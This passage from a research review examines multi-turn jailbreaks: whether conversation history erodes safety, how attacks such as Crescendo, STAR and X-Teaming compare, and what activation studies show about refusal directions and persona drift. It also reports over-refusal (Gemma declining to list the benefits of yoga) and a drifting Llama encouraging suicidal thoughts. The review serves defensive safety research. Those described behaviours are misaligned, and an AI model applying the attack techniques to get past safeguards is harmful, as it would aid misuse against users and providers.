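Two quite different explanations could produce this curve. The model may never give way in 28% of conversations and have a 22% risk of doing so at each reply in the rest. Or all conversations may be alike, with a 16% chance that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one and a 6% chance that an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one. The risk doesn't rise over time in either explanation. This isn't evidence against erosion, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three such points. The curve is also nearly flat by the 20th reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a decline that continues late into the conversations.

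The full sequence of labels for each conversation would help distinguish the possible explanations. If some conversations never produce an unsafe reply and the others don't recover after one, the hazard should fall and safe replies should never follow unsafe ones. If all conversations switch back and forth between safe and unsafe replies, the hazard should stay level and recoveries should be common. If safety limits erode during a conversation, the hazard should rise. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests report the time to the first unsafe reply and any recovery afterwards.

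Even a rising hazard (the chance of failure at a given turn, if there has been none before) would not show that the longer history was the cause, because the simulated user's messages changed as the conversation went on. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would also have to send the same late message with less history before it.

### How far repeated tries go

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took the sceptical side in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, which later researchers cite when they ask whether an attack needs its conversation history. The strongest version of the sceptical view is that a multi-turn attack achieves about as much as the same number of fresh single-turn attempts.

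Some published rises in attack success fit a constant risk per turn. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety testing, raised its maximum conversation length from five turns to six and then seven. Its overall defect rate, a measure of unsafe outcomes, rose from 5.7% to 6.7% and then 7.9%. *SAGE* says the cause could be the context the model retains or simply more opportunities. If the defect rate is a share of conversations, 5.7% in five turns implies a risk of about 1.2% per turn. That constant risk would produce rates of 6.8% in six turns and 7.9% in seven, almost exactly the observed figures.

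The match is weaker for individual model families. Phi-3 models reached 11.5% at seven turns, above the 9.1% that a constant risk predicts, and *SAGE* notes that they refused early in conversations but not later. Mistral models reached 9.5%, below the predicted 11.3%. The overall agreement may therefore be partly luck.

Repetition has limits, though. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations with two to six user messages each. They ran these scripts and older sets up to ten times against each model and counted a script as successful if any run worked. Each run started a new conversation, so any gain from the extra runs came from repetition alone. The table compares some of their success rates (in percent), as scored by GPT-4o-mini, with what the formula for independent tries predicts from the average success rate of one run.

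| Scripts and target | One run | Five runs: observed | Five runs: predicted | Ten runs: observed | Ten runs: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.6 | 66.5 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 95.5 |
| RedQueen, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38.3 | 78.1 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 99.2 |
| CoSafe, GPT-4.1-mini | 55.2 | 64.0 | 98.2 | 66.3 | 100.0 |

Repetition helped in every row, but always less than the formula predicts. The formula holds for a single request with a fixed chance of success, but a benchmark contains many requests with different chances. Most of the CoSafe scripts that ever worked on GPT-4.1-mini seem to have worked on the first attempt, and most of those that failed the first time failed all ten times. The 40% and 92% at the start of this section are therefore upper limits for a test set whose average chance of success is 5%.

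How an attacker uses the attempts also matters. Novikova and colleagues compared their own attack with Crescendo, GOAT and ActorBreaker, and allowed every method at most 20 queries to the target per run, including any that the attacker later deleted from the history. On HarmBench goals, one run of their attack succeeded on 24.4% of goals against GPT-4o. The best rival reached 15.6%, even with five runs and up to 100 queries. The order was the same for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B.

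The attack by Novikova and colleagues removes each failed exchange from what the target reads, but the attacker keeps a record of what it tried and why it failed. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that this record accounted for most of the gain. An attacker can therefore improve between attempts without the target becoming any weaker. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish this improvement from erosion of the target's limits or from repeated independent attempts.

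### The same message with and without its history

The most direct way to test for erosion is to send the same final message both after the conversation and alone. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with 1,500 scripted conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script has five user messages, starting with neutral questions and ending with the full harmful request and an innocent-sounding reason for it.

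The full statement matters because it lets Kumarappan and Mujoo's last message stand alone. In the experiment by Russinovich and colleagues, the last message referred back to the model's previous reply, so it made little sense without the history. Kumarappan and Mujoo also compared one final reply with one other reply, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

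| Model | Illegal activities: with history | Without | Offensive content: with history | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5 | 0.7 | 97.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 27.4 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4 | 11.8 | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

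For illegal activities, the conversation history raised the success rate by about 32 points for GPT-4o and 33 for GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that erosion exists, but it is far from universal. The history made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on offensive content it lowered the success rate by 8 points for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5 mini. Those drops are larger than chance would normally produce with 500 scripts, although the scripts all follow one template and so are not really independent.

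Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the GPT family as highly vulnerable to conversational history, but the average change across the two subjects ranged from 21 points for GPT-4o mini to 1 for GPT-5 mini. They chose their templates after testing several for effectiveness, which may have favoured scripts that work well as conversations. In those tests, more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals, so here too the history could protect the model.

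Even if history has a large effect, a conversation isn't necessarily the attacker's best choice. Instead of holding a five-message conversation, the attacker could send the last message alone in five fresh attempts. If all requests were equally hard, the formula would give five attempts a 3.5% success rate on GPT-4o mini for illegal activities, compared with 33.5% for the conversation. On GPT-4o, five attempts would reach 80%, compared with 59.4%, and on GPT-5, 82%, compared with 43.9%. The requests surely differ in difficulty, so the true figures for repeated attempts would be lower, perhaps much lower. But the comparison shows how both camps could be right, since history can weaken a model's refusals even when repeated attempts work just as well for the attacker.

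*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* starts from attacks that have already worked, removes the earliest messages and has the target reply afresh to the rest. If $v_j$ is the attack's score at turn $j$ and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ is the score after a replay of only the last $k$ messages, then the effective horizon is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Dividing this $k$ by $j$ gives the fraction of the messages that the attack still needs.

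For two-turn attacks, the average fraction was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, which trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning. A two-turn attack can only score 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. Among 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

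The full history is often unnecessary, but some of it usually matters in longer attacks. The method may understate how much the history matters, because each replay with turns deleted is also a new attempt, and an attack that usually needs its history might succeed without it by chance. The deleted turns may also have helped the attacker find the later messages, as the paper acknowledges.

A further experiment in the paper suggests that some of the conversation history can make an attack less likely to succeed. Attacks that had failed on 159 HarmBench goals after five turns each got five more. Some continued from the complete conversation. Others went back to the turn with the highest score, keeping either everything before it or only the shortest stretch that still reproduced that score. Across six target models, X-Teaming's success rate rose by an average of 8.8 points with the complete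 conversation, 10.5 with the full history up to the best turn, and 17.4 with the shortened history. For ActorBreaker, the gains were 14.2, 14.2 and 19.2 points.

The complete conversation never ranked first among the three groups, as it should have if more history always weakened a model. These were failed attacks, so their histories probably contained many refusals, and in Wolf and colleagues' theory a history of refusals also protects the model. The comparison calls for some caution because finding the shortest useful history takes extra replays against the target, so the groups had equal budgets only for the five turns that followed.

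### Folding the conversation into one message

If the turns themselves do the damage, an attack should work less well when the attacker sends all of it at once. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with the human testers' conversations from the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. They used simple rules to combine each conversation's user messages into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The prompt was formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or something resembling a computer program. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 1, and Ha and colleagues counted a score of 0.25 or more as a success, a threshold they had chosen to match the verdicts of two human experts.

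| Target | Original conversation (%) | Three single-prompt layouts (%) | Best of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4, 68.2, 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2, 87.3, 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 63.1, 62.6, 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 88.8, 87.5, 86.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's main claim, that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column. That column counts the best of three attempts, while the original conversation had only one. Ha and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real attacker could not always know which layout to choose. Compared one at a time, the single prompts did better than the conversation in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six. On average, the single prompts succeeded 79% of the time and the conversations 77%.

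That result is still striking, because it means an attacker who already has the messages can usually send them all in one prompt. But when only a perfect score of 1 counted as a success, the single prompts did worse than the conversations in ten of the twelve cases. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations earned a perfect score, compared with between 15.6% and 22.9% of the single prompts. This may be because a reply that has to answer five questions at once has less room for the harmful one.

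The experiment removes the boundaries between turns but not the build-up. When a model answers a list of questions in order, its earlier answers are still in its context as it writes the later ones, so they can influence them. Some tactics do seem to need real turns. For instance, asking the model to carry on from its own refusal lost its effect in a single prompt.

The testers had aimed these conversations at other models, and Ha and colleagues replayed them word for word on new targets, so neither format could be adjusted to the target's replies. They compared two ways of delivering a finished attack, but a multi-turn attacker's main advantage may lie in finding the attack in the first place.

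Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared their scripted conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

This comparison favours the conversations. A different program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single prompts, so the gap may reflect the quality of the writing. Song and colleagues also generated candidate conversation scripts, tried them on several models, kept those that worked well, and used them to train a stronger generator. They do not describe any such filter for the single prompts. The 44.8 points come from categories chosen because single prompts did badly there, which exaggerates the gap further. Their data show that good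 multi-turn scripts exist for many goals, but provide little evidence about what the turns contribute.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Much of the disagreement about which attacks work best comes from how researchers test them. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench goals, once with each attack's original budget and once with a ten-exchange limit for all.

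Two of their three judges, one from Chain of Attack and one from Foot-In-The-Door, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, which ActorBreaker and X-Teaming use, scores harm on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of goals that each attack achieved. "Own" means the original budget or judge, and "all judges" means that all three had to agree.

| Attack | GPT-4o: own budget, own judge | GPT-4o: equal budget, own judge | GPT-4o: own budget, all judges | GPT-4o: equal budget, all judges | GPT-5: equal budget, all judges |
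|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 11.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 25.2 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 18.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

When each attack is run under its own conditions, Chain of Attack ranks first on GPT-4o and Crescendo ranks fourth. With equal budgets and all three judges, Crescendo ranks first and Foot-In-The-Door last. ActorBreaker loses the most from the smaller budget, and Foot-In-The-Door loses the most from the stricter judging. With only 159 goals, a gap of seven or eight points, like the one between Crescendo and X-Teaming on GPT-4o, could easily be due to chance.

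Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 drops from 81.1% under the attack's own conditions to 11.3%. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model has almost no resistance to multi-turn attacks.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks. When they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with the equivalent parts from the other attacks, success fell substantially. Changing the rules for revising a message or deciding when to retry made a smaller difference. The two best attacks both write each message in response to the conversation so far. So although a bigger budget helps, the content of the messages matters a great deal when budgets are equal.

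Another of their tests compared Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's, holding the other parts fixed. X-Teaming tries a new strategy on each run, whereas Crescendo has only one, and its runs differ only through random variation in the wording. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's took longer to reach about the same level. Repeating one good approach can therefore work as well as planning many.

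None of these results isolates erosion, because every attack compared used a conversation. They do show that a difference between two published success rates is poor evidence that one conversation weakens a model's safety limits more than another. Equal budgets alone don't make results comparable across studies either. Novikova and colleagues gave Crescendo a larger budget than Zhang and colleagues did, with five runs of up to 20 queries each against GPT-4o, and it succeeded on 6.7% of HarmBench goals with the larger of their two attacking models. The two studies used different judges, and Novikova and colleagues used attacking models from early 2024.

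Having several judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. When Song and colleagues scored their scripts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample and with the GPT judge on only 13%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they agreed with the GPT judge more often than with Llama Guard, 89% to 78%. A judge that works well on one model's replies may fail on another's. If one judge misses most real successes, a rule that requires all judges to agree will miss them too.

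### What a sound test must report

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They recorded each attack result along with the target model, the judge, the attacker's level of access and the number of attempts. If a study left out these details, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear. They also call for researchers to fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise an experimenter can keep trying until the result looks impressive.

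Evaluations of multi-turn attacks should count retries, restarts and messages that the attacker deletes from the history as part of the attacker's budget. They should report the success rate both for a single run and for several.

These details make attacks comparable, but a claim of erosion needs a control as well. In the guessing game, suppose that the player's last message is a complete request for the secret word. An experimenter could send it under several conditions:

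| What the host reads before the last message | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The chance of success without any history |
| A friendly chat about cooking, as long as the real game | Whether length alone weakens the host |
| The player's earlier questions, each with a refusal | Whether past refusals protect the host |
| The real game, including the hints the host gave | Whether the host's own concessions weaken it |
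| Nothing, with as many fresh attempts as the real game had turns | Whether the player would do better by starting again |

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared an empty history with a real one. The comparison shows that the history mattered, but not which part of it. Their scripts contained several harmless answers and a claim about the user's job, and either could have made the last request look legitimate.

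A study that follows conversations turn by turn should also report the hazard at each turn and how many conversations that figure is based on. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, for example, attacks that succeeded on the opening message left only 12 conversations in which erosion could have appeared.

Finally, judges need to be checked over as many attempts as the attacker makes. Even a judge that wrongly marks only 2% of harmless replies as harmful has an 18% chance of reporting at least one false success over ten independent harmless replies, and a 64% chance over fifty.

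## What changes inside the model during a multi-turn attack

When Kumarappan and Mujoo sent GPT-4o the same final message with and without the earlier conversation, the replies often differed, so the model's computation must have differed by the time it began to answer. To find out how, researchers record the numbers that open models such as Llama compute while producing a reply.

### Reading activations

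A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B), which a few dozen layers of computation update in turn. One can picture the list as an arrow, like an embedding, but this arrow also depends on all the text before the token.

To find out where harm shows up, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests and record the activations at the same layer and the same place in the text. If $\mu$ is the average for the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, then

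$$r = \mu - \nu$$

points from harmless to harmful. For a new conversation with activations $x$, the projection $x \cdot \hat r$ gives its position along that direction, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Some researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, on the two sets of activations.

Both methods pick up any differences between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful requests mention chemistry more often than the harmless ones, the direction will partly track chemistry. To reduce this problem, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) trained its directions on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

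Even a clean separation in activations is only a correlation. To show that a difference in activations affects the reply, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the reply changes. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) did this in Qwen2.5-3B with two questions of the same form, one dangerous and one about baking. Replacing activations at certain layers and tokens was enough to trigger a refusal. At others, the altered model began its reply with "I'm", as a refusal might, but continued with "happy". Judging compliance by a reply's first word, as Russinovich and colleagues did in their swear-word test, can therefore be misleading.

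### The refusal direction

Most of this research starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers averaged activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, at the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests.

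They then intervened in two ways. Erasing the direction means subtracting the projection at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Adding the direction means replacing $x$ with $x + r$ at one layer. Across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

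This is strong evidence of a causal role, but all the tests used single messages, and the direction did not account for every refusal. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of HarmBench goals without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

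Later researchers have mostly disputed that a single direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but far from identical. Yet in all three models tested, pushing the activations along any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

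A second revision, which matters more for conversations, separates harmfulness from refusal. Both *Minionese* and Husieva and Alvarez describe the work behind it, by Zhao and colleagues (2025). At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful, and at the marker that ends the user's turn, they group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction by intervening on each direction. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. A multi-turn attack might work by preventing the model from representing the request as harmful, or by preventing that representation from leading to a refusal.

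### How Crescendo's replies appear inside Llama

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked inside two models during Crescendo attacks: Llama-3-8B and RR, the version with added defences that human testers also attacked. RR's training method is called circuit breaking. It takes harmful single-turn exchanges and adjusts the model until its activations on the reply are at right angles to those of the original model. The training penalty is

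$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(a_{\text{original}},\, a_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $a$ stands for the activations on the reply. A second part of the training keeps activations on harmless exchanges as they were. In the developers' tests, single-turn attacks succeeded against such models only 3.8% of the time on average, but automated Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, against 64.2% for the ordinary Llama.

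Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied the final harmful reply in each. They fed that reply back into the model, first with only the user message that prompted it, then adding one earlier exchange at a time until the full conversation was included. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any change in the model's activations for it came from the history.

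The researchers measured the change with probes that label each token of a reply as harmful or harmless. They trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges, and the probes correctly labelled 99.7% of held-out tokens for Llama and 99.9% for RR. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so parts of one reply could be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate those figures.

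As the conversation history grew, the probes labelled less of the final reply as harmful. In most of the conversations, the sharpest drop came when the second-to-last exchange was added. With the full history, the reply's activations were closer to those of harmless replies. When the researchers instead put a blunt statement of the harmful goal before the same reply, the probes labelled considerably more of its tokens as harmful.

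This explains fairly well why the defence did not transfer. Circuit breaking changes what the model does when its activations fall in the region typical of harmful single-turn replies. The activations for a reply at the end of a Crescendo conversation mostly fall outside that region, among those the training was designed to preserve.

### What "represents the reply as benign" means

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the model represents these replies as more benign than harmful, because a probe trained on single-turn exchanges classifies the replies' activations as harmless. They caution that the probe may be responding to some other difference between single-turn exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

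In the guessing game, a monitor might be trained to spot leaks using games where the player demands the word and the host blurts out a description. It could then miss "a portable lamp with glass sides" at the end of a long chat about camping. That mistake would show that leaks look different in a long chat, but it wouldn't show whether the host knew it had given the word away.

The experiment has other gaps. The last message of a Crescendo attack often refers back to earlier replies, so part of the first sharp drop may come from restoring the context that shows what the message is about. The experiment also included no comparison with an equally long but harmless history or with attacks that failed. The probes show where the activations lay, but the study did not test whether moving them back would have produced a refusal.

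Husieva and Alvarez seem to contradict this conclusion. They argue that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harm from the model. They ran Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and read activations at the end of the user's message instead of in the reply. In these activations, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as the turns went by. The signal was strongest with the full history, and generally weaker when the researchers deleted the history or combined it into one message.

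Both findings can be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on single-turn harm recognises the reply, whereas the best direction in the later study came from multi-turn attacks. The model may hold information about harm in a form that single-turn safety training never connected to refusal. In support of this, Husieva and Alvarez found only a weak similarity between their harmfulness directions and the direction that separated successful from failed attacks.

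Their evidence is also correlational, as they acknowledge, and later attack messages may just be more explicit. Their multi-turn direction separates attacks pursuing harmful goals from ordinary dialogues about harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the style of the attacking program. A control that put harmless filler before the bare request gave a less consistent direction, so length alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

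### Changing the history and keeping the question

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation history as moving a model from a refusing state to a complying one. The paper's method, STAR, gives the model a role, words the harmful request more mildly and continues for up to seven turns. If the model refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the history with a bland substitute. STAR succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench goals against Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge.

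The most useful experiments kept the final question fixed and changed what came before it. Compliance fell when the researchers shuffled the earlier scenes of the role-play or cut each scene short. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. These experiments show that the history affected the outcome, though they intervened on the text and not on the activations. The shuffling result is harder to interpret, because a shuffled story is also less coherent.

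However, conversation history explains only part of the attack's success. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed it, so that STAR sent each message separately, success on Llama-3-8B fell by 25.5%. The attack still succeeded on roughly 70% of goals, whether that figure means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. They call accumulated history fundamental to the failure, but much of the attack's success evidently came from the role, the milder wording and repeated attempts.

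They also projected Llama-3-8B's activations onto the refusal direction. The final-layer values were:

| Input | Projection |
|---|---|
| Original harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.008 |

About 94% of the drop had happened by the end of the first turn. These numbers look more like one large drop followed by small changes than the steady drift away from refusal that the paper's abstract describes, and Li, Zhang and colleagues say in their analysis that failure does not require gradual erosion. The first turn also replaced the blunt request with a milder one inside a role, so most of the drop may be due to the new message rather than the conversation history.

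An attack can succeed without a low projection. The strongest X-Teaming and ActorBreaker conversations kept clearly positive projections, yet those attacks succeeded on 85.5% and 79% of HarmBench goals against the same model, compared with 89% for STAR. A low projection also does not by itself indicate a successful attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing have low projections too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a Llama-3-8B model trained to have several refusal directions, prompt-based jailbreaks weakened the directions by 10% to 58% but did not suppress them all.

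### Fading attention to early instructions

One common explanation is that a model loses track of its opening instructions as the conversation grows. A model combines information from earlier tokens by a process called attention, which gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and a weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Attention weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces the share left for earlier ones. If all tokens had equal scores, a 100-token instruction would receive 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one. Real scores are very unequal, and training can teach a model to keep giving instructions a high weight.

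The effect of Llama-2's system prompt shows that opening instructions can matter a lot for some models. But none of the experiments above strengthened or weakened attention to those instructions during an attack and counted the refusals, as a direct test would require. Husieva and Alvarez cite an attack by Du and colleagues (2025) that, according to the paper's title, works by "attention shifting", but a successful attack can't replace that test.

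Some indirect evidence counts against fading attention as a general explanation. STAR's projection had almost vanished after one turn, and one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations took only four turns. Husieva and Alvarez gave Gemma no system prompt, because its format has no place for one, and multi-turn attacks still worked on it. Gemma had no opening instructions to attend to, so the weakening in that case must have had another source.

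### Consistency with earlier replies

Foot-In-The-Door compares a model's concessions to a person's commitments. On this view, a model that has partly answered a question continues because of what it has already written.

Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest to testing this. In one experiment they put the entire conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message, so nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The probe results for both versions of Llama-3-8B were nearly identical to those for the normal conversation, and the attacks generally still worked. So the model did not seem to treat its own words differently from a user's.

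Another experiment prevented the final reply from drawing directly on the earlier replies. The probe's harmfulness reading then rose for some final replies but barely changed for others, which presumably depended more on the user's messages. Although the experiment altered the model's attention, it again measured the effect with the probe and did not test whether the model would then comply or refuse.

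The refusals that Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted provide better evidence that earlier replies influence behaviour. A refusal gives the model an example to be consistent with, but it also labels the request as harmful, which may help the model recognise the next version of it. Together, the experiments suggest that the content of earlier replies affects behaviour, but they provide little evidence that models tend to stay consistent with a reply because it was their own.

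### Safety training concentrated in the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with an apology will go on to refuse, but if it is made to open with agreement, the training does little to stop it from complying. Working with Gemma and Llama-2, they argued that protecting the early tokens during further training makes safety harder to undo. The importance of the first tokens is also consistent with Wei and colleagues' attack on GPT-4, which stopped working when they changed the opening it required the model to use.

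*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested the idea by changing the training. The method lowered the probability of unsafe text throughout the reply, not just at the start. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 under standard training to 9.0 under the new method. Those models also resisted attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful reply. This evidence comes from an intervention, but it covers only single replies.

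Models also retain some information about harm after they start a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. They contained a clear signal of harm, which was stronger when the marker was inserted later in the reply.

Shallow training explains well why a harmful reply continues once it has started. It explains less about why a model complies at turn eight, because each turn begins a new reply, and the model can refuse at the start of each one. The conversation history must first make a compliant opening more likely. Shallow training doesn't explain how that happens, only why that change is enough to produce a harmful reply.

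### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model can write in the voice of many characters, and training teaches it to play a helpful assistant by default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model departs from that default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 roles, then subtracted the average activations of the role-playing replies from those of the default replies. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that points towards the assistant.

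In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The drift looks more like a response to the current request than a gradual weakening, although the user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far.

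Lu and colleagues tested whether drift leads to harm by having a model answer an unrelated question in some role, then asking it a harmful question. The first reply's distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harm in the second ($r$ between 0.39 and 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

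They also intervened. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis $v$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Capping leaves activations $h$ above the minimum unchanged and raises lower ones to it. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks consisted of a role in the system prompt and one question, so the result provides little evidence about long attacks. In one longer conversation, with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

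Persona drift therefore has the best evidence from interventions of the four explanations, but it probably covers only some attacks. It fits STAR, which relies on a role, better than it fits Crescendo and ActorBreaker. Those two often ask ordinary factual or how-to questions, and Lu and colleagues found that practical how-to requests kept models close to the assistant persona.

### What the explanations predict about editing the history

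Clearing the history should help under nearly all of these explanations, so a full reset cannot tell them apart. Smaller edits could:

| Explanation | Should restore refusals | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Repeating the instructions just before the last message | Replacing the model's concessions with harmless text of equal length |
| Consistency with earlier replies | Replacing concessions with refusals | Removing unrelated small talk |
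| Training concentrated in the first words | Restarting the reply with a cautious opening | Any edit that leaves the opening words unchanged |
| Persona drift | Removing the role, or following it with a plain task | Removing technical questions and answers |

Experimenters have tried only some of these edits. Inserting refusals reduced compliance, as the consistency explanation predicts, but it might also have changed the opening words or pulled the model back towards its assistant persona. To separate these effects, experimenters would have to make each edit on the same conversations and record the refusals, opening words and activations every time.

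Under any of the four explanations, a reset doesn't remove the role and the milder wording if the user writes them into every message, as STAR does.

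## Tests of commercial models and records of real use

Outsiders can test a closed commercial model by sending it messages and scoring the replies, or study conversations other people have had with it, but they cannot read its activations. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has used both methods. In May 2026 it published a test of 15 closed models, and in August its threat-intelligence group, Talos, published a study of logs that attackers had left on their computers.

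### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could adapt to the replies and made 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations. The table gives the success rates for nine of the models.

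| Model | Single prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

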